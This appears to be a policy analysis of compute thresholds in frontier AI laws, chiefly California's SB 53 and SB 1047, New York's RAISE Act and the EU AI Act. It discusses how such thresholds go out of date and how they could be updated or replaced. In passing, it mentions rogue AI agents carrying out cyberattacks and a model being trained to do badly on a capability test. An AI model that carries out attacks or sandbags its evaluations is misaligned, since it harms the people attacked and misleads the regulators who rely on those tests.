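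Because California's count is cumulative, a model can also cross the threshold long after its release. If a company releases a model at 9 × 10^25 operations and uses 3 × 10^24 more each month for further reinforcement learning, the total passes 10^26 in the fourth month. Only the company's engineers could know the date, because nothing visible happens when the model crosses the threshold.

Other companies often do the fine-tuning, especially when a developer has published a model's weights. SB 53 counts only the computing power that a company itself has used or intends to use toward its threshold, so a start-up that adapts someone else's enormous model with a small amount of computing power is not a frontier developer. By contrast, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing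 power that went into the original.

Engineers also disagree about the unit. Chips do arithmetic faster but less exactly on shorter numbers, and the state definitions refer to "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying the length of the numbers. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, noted that older chips typically run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and that Nvidia's Rubin chips run 4.4 times as fast. Two companies that rent the same chips for the same number of days could therefore correctly report totals that differ by a factor of four.

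### Frontier models below the line

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who oversees the company's policy on scaling its models safely, said that outsiders generally overestimated the computing behind its Claude models. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and some with considerably fewer. The financial newswire 财联社 reported the same figure in *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026).

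McCandlish did not say which models he meant, how many there were or how much computing each one took. He said only "most", so the largest may be above the line. The LessWrong commenter guessed that several versions of Claude Opus were below it and that Claude Mythos and Claude Fable were above it. Another outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had earlier speculated that Mythos was at around 10^27, which Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes. backslashN reported that McCandlish had confirmed on social media that his figure included reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining. If so, the models he meant would be below California's line as well as below a line that counted pretraining alone.

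Nobody outside Anthropic has checked the claim, which makes the company look more efficient at training than its rivals. But McCandlish also said that a lower threshold, which Anthropic has recommended since June 2026, would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, so he was not asking for lighter regulation. Anthropic had said something similar before. In early 2025, the business professor Ethan Mollick published a correction, quoted by the programmer and AI writer Willison, passing on Anthropic's statement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". The final SB 1047 would not have covered that model, which fell below both its compute and cost thresholds.

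Anthropic can afford to train above 10^26, but evidently found that it could make better models with smaller runs. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, as Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* for the research group Epoch AI. The run in the worked example would cost about 1% of that.

The legal effect depends on whether Anthropic has trained even one model above the 10^26 line. If it has, it is a large frontier developer and must keep publishing and following a framework. Some duties under SB 53, such as the transparency report before release, would still apply only to models above the line, so its smaller models would be exempt from them even if they were among the best in the world. If it has trained none, SB 53 does not cover the company. McCandlish also blamed reliance on the 10^26 line for leaving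 the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, likewise reported that SB 53 did not cover the incident, though whether it does is directly at issue in California's lawsuit against OpenAI.

### How a fixed number loses its meaning

McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress in capability to better algorithms. Developers find better ways to arrange a model, choose its data and adjust its weights, and each improvement lets them reach the same performance with fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g every year, then a capability that took 10^26 operations at the start takes

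10^26 ÷ g^t

after t years. With g = 3 and t = 2, that is 10^26 ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25.

Estimates of g vary. "Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" (Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match one 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" (Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2024) estimated that it halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year.

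| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after two years | Needed after four years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 4.3 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 5-fold | 4 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 1.4 years |

At the threefold rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations when Biden signed his order in October 2023 would take about 3 × 10^24 in December 2026, less than a third of the EU's threshold. At the fastest rate in the table, within four years it would take fewer operations than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020.

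These estimates track how quickly the compute needed to train a model to match an earlier score falls, mostly on predicting text or classifying images. Nobody has shown that the compute needed to train a model that can plan a cyberattack falls at the same rate, and it could fall faster or slower. An improvement that works on small models may also help large ones less. The decline itself is much less doubtful than its rate, though, and even on the slowest estimate the compute needed halves roughly every 16 months.

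The most capable model the law exempts therefore keeps getting better while the text stays the same. Under the threefold estimate, a model trained just below 10^26 in the law's third year is about as capable as one trained with 9 × 10^26 when the law began.

### Capability that the count leaves out

A company can also produce a capable model with relatively little computing through distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a stronger model. Suppose the strong model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and the distilled copy took 2 × 10^25. The copy may do most of what the original does, but counting only its own training puts it at a fifth of California's threshold. Adding the operations the strong model used to write the copy's training data would raise the total a little, because writing text takes far less computing than the original training. Counting all of the strong model's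 training would put the copy over the threshold, but a start-up that distilled a rival's model would not know how many operations that training took.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly extended to models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

Reinforcement learning is different because California counts its compute. It can still weaken the link between compute and capability if it adds a lot of ability for relatively few operations. Some evidence for this came out on the same day as McCandlish's disclosure, in an argument about a different proxy. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that companies agree to limit pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied with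 figures that IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* (2026) reports. His capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text almost equally well, yet o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicts text best but scores below both o1 and o3, so a limit on pretraining loss would have stopped it before the higher-scoring o3. Scores also rose from 130 to 140 across three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, with almost no change in loss. Kaplan's figures are evidence against a threshold based only on pretraining. They are weaker evidence against California's threshold, which counts cumulative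 operations, because they do not show how many operations the reinforcement learning took.

Training thresholds don't count the computing a model uses when it answers. Newer models can work through a problem at length before replying, and users who pay for more of this often get better answers. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that this threatens to break the whole threshold approach. He thought OpenAI's deep research tool, built on o3, might outperform a system pretrained with 10^26 operations while itself staying below that threshold.

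Counting the computing a model uses to answer questions would remove the threshold's main advantage, because nobody knows before release how long users will let the model think. That time also varies from one question to the next, so the same model could be above the line for one user and below it for another. Ord suggested that the law could keep the 10^26 line and add a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to make good use of long thinking. The lower line would reintroduce judgement, since someone would have to decide when a model makes good use of long thinking.

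Long thinking also has limits. Ord noted that a person who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its usual computing might be unable to use most of it, because getting past each plateau takes substantial research. A model's training therefore still partly limits what users can get from it, so the training count still has some value.

### Models above the line that pose little risk

A fixed threshold also covers more ordinary models as computing becomes cheaper. Kumar and Manning, using Epoch AI's data, reported that in April 2025 about 30 publicly available models had taken more than 10^25 operations to train and 2 had taken more than 10^26, and they projected the totals to the end of 2028.

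They started with all the computing used for AI, which they assumed would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Then they divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions they had found for 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of training compute.

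| Line | Models in April 2025 | Median projection for end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The number of models above the higher threshold grows about fortyfold, and the number above the lower one grows five- to sixfold. A threshold that instead covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year.

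McCandlish's disclosure gives a reason to doubt the higher projection, which assumes that companies will keep concentrating their training compute in very large runs. In 2026 Anthropic mostly did not. OpenAI had already broken the pattern in 2025, when it used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, according to an Epoch estimate reported by Transformer. Transformer's reasons for the drop were partly temporary, since chips were scarce and companies had found cheaper ways to improve models, and Epoch's researchers expected GPT-6 to return to larger runs. Kumar and Manning also warned that their data omit many lesser-known models, which would raise the true count. The projections are best read as evidence that the count could grow several times over within a law's first few years.

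Many of the models above a fixed line will pose little special risk. GPT-4 is still above the EU's threshold, although models that anyone can download now outperform it. By 2028 a company might train a customer-service model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and California would classify it as a frontier model even if the leading developers were using a hundred times as many. Kumar and Manning also thought it unclear whether the EU's rules would cover image and video generators such as OpenAI's Sora, which can be very large without being able to help anyone make a weapon.

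In the EU, the provider of an old or harmless model can try to rebut the presumption. A developer in California has no such route, though its duties are lighter. If California's threshold captures a harmless model, the result is mainly paperwork, so this error does less harm than missing a dangerous model. That would change if a legislature attached heavier duties to the same threshold.

### The incentive to stay just under

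A company planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations can get under SB 53's compute threshold by cutting the run by a little over 9%. If algorithms improve threefold a year, about a month of progress would make up the lost performance. Kumar and Manning noted that rules of this kind could discourage the release of models above the threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* cites Goodhart's law here, that a measure stops being a good measure once people have a reason to aim at it.

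The incentive to keep a model just below a threshold depends on the duties that apply above it. Under SB 53, a developer just above the threshold must publish documents and report incidents, which costs very little compared with a training run of around $100 million. The incentive is strongest for a company with large revenue that has never crossed the threshold, because its first frontier model would trigger all the heavier duties. A company that has already crossed it gains less from keeping its next model small. In the EU, staying under 10^25 FLOP gives less protection because the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk.

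No public evidence shows that a developer has reduced a training run's compute to avoid one of these laws. McCandlish attributed his figures, which could look like avoidance, to efficiency, and he argued for a lower threshold that would cover more of his own company's models. Because most compute totals are secret, though, an outsider could not tell whether a company had deliberately stayed under the threshold or had trained efficiently.

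### A first filter or the only gate

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler gave the best-known defence of these numbers in "Training Compute Thresholds" (2024). They accepted that compute is a crude measure of risk but thought it good enough for a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They argued that the law should not use compute alone to decide what safeguards a model needs. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on their work to compare three places to set the threshold. A threshold above the frontier, then 10^26, would pick up novel models with capabilities that are hard to predict. One at the frontier, then 10^25, might cover models that were already dangerous. One below the frontier, at 10^24, would be the most cautious but might burden harmless models.

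Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, took the opposite view in "On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy" (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, so fixed thresholds were likely to fail. Better data, better methods and training after the first run could raise a model's capability without a matching rise in compute. When she wrote, the largest models were still mostly the best ones, so her argument was partly a prediction. GPT-4.5's score below o3 and McCandlish's account of Claude have since supported it.

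Governor Newsom complained that SB 1047 covered large models whatever their risk. After vetoing it, he commissioned the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which appeared in June 2025. The report agreed that size alone should not decide which models the law covers, and called for it to consider evaluations of risk and a model's "downstream footprint" as well (Jackson 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*). It also described the move towards models that improve when they have more time to think (TIME, *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*). Three months later, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses only a compute threshold to decide which models it covers.

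In "The Governance Misspecification Problem" (2024), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI describe this kind of failure, in which a law relies on a proxy that stops serving its purpose because of careless drafting or unforeseen technological change. They adapted the term from AI research, where a system trained to maximise a badly chosen score can learn to do something its designers never wanted. A compute threshold is especially vulnerable because it uses compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk, and either link can break. Algorithmic progress weakens the first link. Safeguards and decisions about who gets access to a model weaken the second, since a capable model behind good safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one whose weights anybody can download.

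The defence and the criticism are compatible if the number is a first filter. A first filter can include harmless models, because a closer look will clear them, but it must not miss dangerous ones, because nobody will look at those again. The threshold should therefore be low and followed by a second test. The EU's design roughly fits that description, with a threshold of 10^25, a chance to rebut the presumption and a power to designate smaller models. The state laws have only the 10^26 threshold, with no later test to bring in models it misses. McCandlish's disclosure is therefore a much more serious problem for California, New York and Illinois than for the EU.

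## How a numeric threshold can be kept up to date

The United States has tried to keep a computing threshold current before. In the 1990s it restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration raised it repeatedly so that American manufacturers could stay competitive. Then the unit stopped being a useful measure, and for several years, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the controls achieved little.

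An AI threshold is hard to keep up to date because its two main errors call for opposite corrections. Better algorithms let smaller training runs produce dangerous models, which is a reason to lower the threshold, while cheaper computing puts more ordinary models above it, which is a reason to raise it. Maldonado's article for the Center for Data Innovation, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites an Epoch AI projection that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover some capable small models, but it would also add many more ordinary ones. An official who can only change the number therefore has to make one error worse to reduce the other.

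### The EU's presumption, designation and delegated act

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider to act first, by notifying the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 operations or of learning that the model will. The notice may therefore reach the Commission before training ends.

The provider can argue that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk. According to Maldonado, the test is whether the model is less capable than the most advanced models. A company that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations in 2027 will probably have a better case than one that did so in 2024, because the best models will be further ahead by then. Rebuttals can therefore exempt ordinary models from the heavier duties without a change to the threshold, though the Commission has to consider each model separately. The provider also supplies the evidence, and a company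 that wants to avoid those duties has little reason to look hard for dangerous abilities.

A model below the threshold is covered only if the Commission designates it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts, using the unweighted factors in Annex XIII. Designation is the only EU device that can cover a small, very capable model while leaving other small models alone. But a company whose model is below the threshold does not have to notify anyone, so the Commission may learn what the model can do only after its release. The company can also challenge a designation in the EU's General Court, where both sides can dispute how much each factor should count. After six months, it can ask the Commission to reconsider if it has new reasons.

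To change the threshold, the Commission adopts a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. It consults experts from the member states and sends the act to the European Parliament and the Council, which have three months to object and can extend that period by three more. If neither objects, the new threshold becomes law without needing a majority vote in its favour.

The Act's text as of July 27, 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25, so the Commission had not used this power by then. No designation of a model below the threshold and no successful rebuttal is publicly known. A rebuttal could succeed without becoming public, because the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk but need not explain why it left one off. The record is also short, since the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2, 2026.

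### California's yearly recommendation

SB 53 leaves changes to the threshold to the legislature, with advice from California's Department of Technology, which otherwise approves and oversees the state's IT projects. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department recommends updates each year so that "frontier model" still refers to models at the frontier and "large frontier developer" to companies with ample resources. It must also align its recommendations with any federal definition, to the extent that this suits the purposes of SB 53. If Congress adopted a different threshold, the department would have a reason to recommend the same one.

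An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53*, lists the removal of this power among changes that addressed opponents' concerns. Another argument for the removal is that the attorney general also enforces the law and could have changed the definition to cover a particular company. But the amendment left no official able to update the definition without a legislative vote.

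The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have left more to officials. The Legislature's digest describes yearly regulations from the Government Operations Agency, which a new board would have had to approve. If the agency did nothing, the original figure would have stayed in force. Under the bill's text, the dollar amounts would also have risen with inflation. This would have made the cost test worse, because the $100 million figure would have risen while computing grew cheaper.

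Under SB 53, even a prompt change takes a long time. Suppose the department recommends a lower line on January 1, 2027, using evidence it gathered the previous October. The legislature agrees, and the new law, like most Californian statutes, takes effect the following January. By then the evidence is 15 months old. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it has fallen by

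3^1.25 ≈ 3.9

in that time. A line that was right at 3 × 10^25 when the department studied it ought to be below 10^25 when companies first have to obey it.

An urgency statute would take effect at once but needs a two-thirds vote in each house. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both, as Rob Wiblin points out in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. He argues that AI systems could be doing essentially all the work of designing their successors by the summer of 2027, so any rule meant to slow this down has to be in place within nine months at most. His date is an early one, but if he is even roughly right, a yearly cycle is too slow for the models that matter most.

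The department's lack of evidence may be a bigger weakness than its slowness. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. It lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. But the companies that file reports are the ones the law already covers. The statute encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold but doesn't require it, and section 22757.14 gives the department no power to demand anyone's training figures. An annual review based on these reports will therefore contain the least information about the models that the threshold misses. The best public evidence about which models those are is Sam McCandlish's statement about Anthropic's training runs, which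 the company volunteered less than four weeks before the department's first report was due. In August 2026, the state's register of the department's reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed none as filed.

### What the November 2026 report recommends on coverage

California's Government Operations Agency, which includes the Department of Technology, published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* in November 2026. Governor Newsom had requested the report after a series of cyberattacks by AI agents, and four outside experts advised on it. The Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), describes the proposed standards as a baseline that "all AI companies must follow". UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying the Turkish agency Anadolu,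 instead describes them as binding on major developers of advanced models.

Standards for all AI companies would apply to thousands of firms, most of which could not cause a catastrophe, and the 10^26 threshold would not affect who had to follow them. Standards for major developers would still need a definition of "major". Neither the press release nor Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) includes a change to the compute threshold among the recommendations. One of the recommendations, requiring developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, would help whoever sets the next threshold.

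None of this binds anyone until the legislature acts. Legislators were due back on December 7, 2026, so they will probably have the agency's report and the department's first recommendations in the same session, and could change the threshold and the duties together.

### Congress or an official

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a stricter rule in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025). The bill starts with a threshold of 10^26 operations and allows a new definition only if Congress approves it by joint resolution. A joint resolution needs both houses and the president's signature, just as a statute does, so the procedure prompts Congress to act without making it easier to do so. If Congress deadlocks, the old number stays in force.

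A 2026 executive order leaves the definition entirely to an official, who can act within days and use classified test results that no legislature would see. But companies have less warning, and the next administration can undo the arrangement.

An official who has the power to update a threshold quickly may not do so. In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to replace the order's interim threshold of 10^26 with its own technical conditions and to update them regularly. The department proposed a rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump rescinded the order four months later, so it never replaced the interim threshold.

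### Tests of the company

A legislature can also base the threshold on the developer instead of the model. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in "Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance" (2025). They suggested a trigger such as $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development. They argued that much of the danger comes from how a company works across all its models, including those it uses only internally, so a law should not wait for one model to cross a threshold.

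A spending threshold is steadier than a compute threshold, because a developer that learns to train with a tenth of the operations usually spends the savings on more experiments and so remains covered by the law. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill for the third quarter of 2026 was nearly $10 billion, or $1 billion every nine or ten days. An accountant can check a developer's spending without deciding whether the compute used to generate synthetic data counts.

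The test fails for a company that gets near the frontier cheaply. The Chinese developer DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of its V3 model cost about $5.6 million. V3 competed with the best American models at the end of 2024. Dollar amounts also go out of date, and legislatures disagree about them from the start. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a revenue test to SB 53 in 2025, to spare smaller start-ups, it chose $100 million. A few months later, the threshold was $500 million.

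The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, listed several kinds of test, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than $500 million a year spent on AI research, more than 500 staff in AI work, and a compute threshold of 10^26 that a commission could adjust. It also included a requirement about what the company's systems could do. A start-up with billions from investors and no sales would meet the fundraising test but not SB 53's revenue test. However, a company's lawyers would have to recheck whether it met the definition after every funding round.

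### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic has proposed combining a lower compute threshold with a test of the developer's revenue or research spending. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the framework Anthropic published in June 2026. It would cover developers that train very large models and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly research spending. Anthropic later gave members of Congress a draft federal bill based on the framework, and the bill sets the compute threshold at 10^25.

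David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom President Trump put in charge of AI policy in 2025, criticized the draft on October 17, 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as accepting that some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but he said that the draft as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

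He has a point if compute is the only test. At the prices in the worked example above, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $11 million, which many start-ups can afford. But the company tests exclude those start-ups. The table applies three laws or proposals to five invented companies.

| Company | Largest run | Money per year | SB 53's heavier duties | 10^25 with Anthropic's company tests | EU duties for systemic risk |
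|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer that trains efficiently | 8 × 10^25 | $20 billion AI revenue | No | Yes | Yes, unless rebutted |
| Start-up | 2 × 10^25 | $40 million AI revenue, $200 million research | No | No | Yes, unless rebutted |
| Laboratory with investors and no sales | 2 × 10^26 | No revenue, $2 billion research | No | Yes | Yes, unless rebutted |
| Software company adding AI to its products | 1.5 × 10^25 | $600 million AI revenue, $300 million research | No | Yes | Yes, unless rebutted |
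| Newcomer with a cheap, very capable model | 6 × 10^24 | $100 million AI revenue, $300 million research | No | No | Only if the Commission designates it |

The company tests don't cover Sacks's start-up while it remains a start-up. His "eventually" applies more strongly to the software company, which earns enough to qualify even though its one training run is unremarkable and it may never have been near the frontier. "Revenue from AI" is also open-textured. If a firm adds an AI assistant to an existing subscription and raises the price by a tenth, either the increase or the whole subscription could count as AI revenue.

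The reply to Sacks depends on the draft's wording, and he is right if the draft omits the company tests. Baker Botts attributes those tests to the June framework and describes the bill as an early, private draft, so the public cannot check whether the bill includes them or still joins them to the compute threshold with "and".

A threshold of 10^25 would also become outdated before long. On the estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 offsets about two years of better algorithms, and the 10^26 figure was more than three years old by December 2026. If Congress adopted 10^25, it would cover more of the capable models than the states do, but it would still need a way to update the number.

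### Definitions by capability

Many of these difficulties come from using compute as a proxy for capability, so a law could specify the capabilities themselves. Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, write a definition based on the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk and revise it regularly. Better algorithms would not weaken such a definition. It would cover a model that could plan an attack on a power grid, however few operations its training took, but not a huge customer-service model.

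The main difficulty with a capability test is timing. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that developers learn what a model can do only after training it, so the test suits rules on release much better than rules on training. The test can also be circular, because someone has to test a model to learn whether the law covers it, while the regulator's right to demand the test may depend on the law covering it. If the developer does the testing, it in effect decides whether the law applies to it. A low compute threshold that triggers only a duty to be tested would remove the circularity, but it would also mean testing many harmless models.

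Tests go out of date too. A score that only the best model reaches in one year may be ordinary the next. A developer that knows the test can also train a model to do badly on it. Open wording, such as "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk", lasts longer because it leaves the choice of test to whoever applies it, but this brings back the uncertainty that a numeric threshold is meant to remove.

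*Legal Considerations* also describes a definition based on what regulators know. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, a chemical is "new" if it is not on a list that the Environmental Protection Agency keeps. Similarly, a model could count as frontier if it is unlike any that regulators have studied. Models would leave the category as regulators came to understand them, without anyone arguing over a new threshold. But regulators would need some way to tell in advance that a model was unfamiliar, and the obvious way is to look at its compute.

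### Legal limits on agencies

Any mechanism that lets a US federal agency change the definition has to withstand legal challenge. Some of the legal limits are procedural. An agency normally publishes a proposal, takes comments, answers them, publishes the final rule and waits 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. The whole process takes from several months to several years. A White House office reviews economically significant rules, which usually adds some months. An agency can skip steps for "good cause", as the Commerce Department did with the waiting period for a rule on chip exports to China in October 2023. Congress can also shorten the process or set a deadline.

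Agencies are also limited because courts decide what a statute means. Under Chevron deference, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and courts now follow an agency's reading only if it persuades them.

Congress told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors". In 2010 the department defined these as motors of up to 3 horsepower, and manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. Today a court would decide for itself which reading was correct.

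An AI statute could lead to the same argument. Suppose Congress covered every model that performs as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, as the California Senate's version of SB 1047 would have done, and an agency announced that 2 × 10^25 operations was now enough to match that performance. Unless the statute gave the agency power to set that figure, a developer that had used 3 × 10^25 operations could ask a court to reject it, and a judge would have to decide how well the 2024 model performed. An agency that expects such a lawsuit may leave the old figure in place.

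*Loper Bright* is much less of an obstacle if Congress writes the power to update the threshold into the statute. But a power to update only "the compute threshold" might not let the agency switch to another measure. The agency would then be in the same position as the officials who kept revising the supercomputer limit after its unit had stopped being a useful measure.

With a broad power to update the threshold, the risk is instead that courts may limit it or strike it down. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking one only twice, both times in 1935. The Court kept this lenient test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), though some commentators had expected a stricter one. The major questions doctrine is the greater threat, since under it courts refuse to find authority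 over matters of great economic or political significance unless Congress clearly granted it.

*Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical licensing law that lets the Commerce Department define frontier models by "technical conditions". The department uses compute for ten years, then adds a capability test when a new kind of system reaches the frontier with very little compute. A sceptical court could hold that Congress never clearly authorised licensing based on capability, which would leave the most dangerous models outside the law.

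These doctrines restrain federal agencies. California's legislature could have let its attorney general adjust SB 53, but it gave way to opposition in the Capitol. The EU's treaties allow delegated acts to change only the "non-essential elements" of a law, so the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold but cannot replace "high impact capabilities" as the test.

Congress could avoid most of the trouble by spelling out the agency's power to update the threshold. The statute would require the agency to reset the compute figure by a fixed date each year, name the other measures it may add or substitute, such as test results or research spending, and state that the aim is to cover the models most able to cause the listed harms. This would give unelected officials a large say in which companies the law covers, which makes such a provision hard to get through a legislature, as SB 53 showed.

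## How courts would give content to "reasonable care" and "appropriate safeguards"

Legislators in California and New York both began with a general duty for frontier AI developers to be careful, which would have left courts to decide how careful they had to be. California's governor vetoed his state's version, and New York's legislature repealed its own. The wording still matters because the same duty governs most American accident lawsuits, which an AI developer can face even in a state with no frontier AI law.

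### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

California legislators amended SB 1047 ten times between March 20 and August 22, 2024, according to its version history (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024). The bill's central duty took three main forms.

The March draft required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one, allowing a margin for safety and for later changes to the model by others. It had to certify the determination under penalty of perjury. A developer that could not make the determination had to adopt a list of safeguards and could not start training while an unreasonable risk remained.

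In June an Assembly committee removed this exemption from the heavier duties. The draft in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) required every covered developer to have a written protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain causes, or comparably grave harm. In auditing, "reasonable assurance" means a high but not absolute degree of confidence.

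In August the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, changed "assurance" to "care". Calvin explained the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill. He wrote that models can behave in ways nobody foresaw and that "reasonable care" is the most common standard in existing tort law, the law of compensation for injuries.

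Suppose a developer tests a model thoroughly but misses one ability, and an attacker uses that ability to cause a disaster. Under the March draft, the developer's certificate would have been wrong, and the developer would have complied only if the mistake was honest and it reported the mistake in time and stopped operating the model. Under the June draft, a court would have asked whether the tests justified the developer's confidence. Under the August draft, the court would have asked whether a sensible developer would have tested differently, and the disaster alone would not have proved a breach.

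The California Legislature's final text attached "reasonable care" to the developer's protocol, its tests, its safeguards before release, and its efforts to make a model's harmful actions traceable. It also banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered:

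- the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol
- how faithfully the developer had followed it
- whether it was worse than, similar to or better than the protocols of developers with comparably powerful models
- how rigorously the developer had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm

The bill described these considerations as "relevant but not conclusive" and, like Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act, gave them no weights. A court could have found evidence on all of them in the company's files without working out how dangerous the model was, which is an advantage when nobody can measure the danger. But a company with excellent paperwork and a weak safeguard might have done well on every one.

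The duty would also have become more definite outside the courts. The bill required each developer to state its protocol's requirements "in an objective manner", in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. From 2027, it required the state's Government Operations Agency to issue yearly guidance, which could clarify the duty further and which developers had to consider. Earlier drafts also provided for model jury instructions, the standard text a judge reads to jurors to explain the law, but the final bill left these out.

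Dario Amodei of Anthropic counted "clarifying the standard of care" among the bill's benefits, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). A critic quoted by SC Media thought "reasonable care" raised new problems and asked who would evaluate it. Under the final bill, the attorney general would have brought cases and courts would have decided them.

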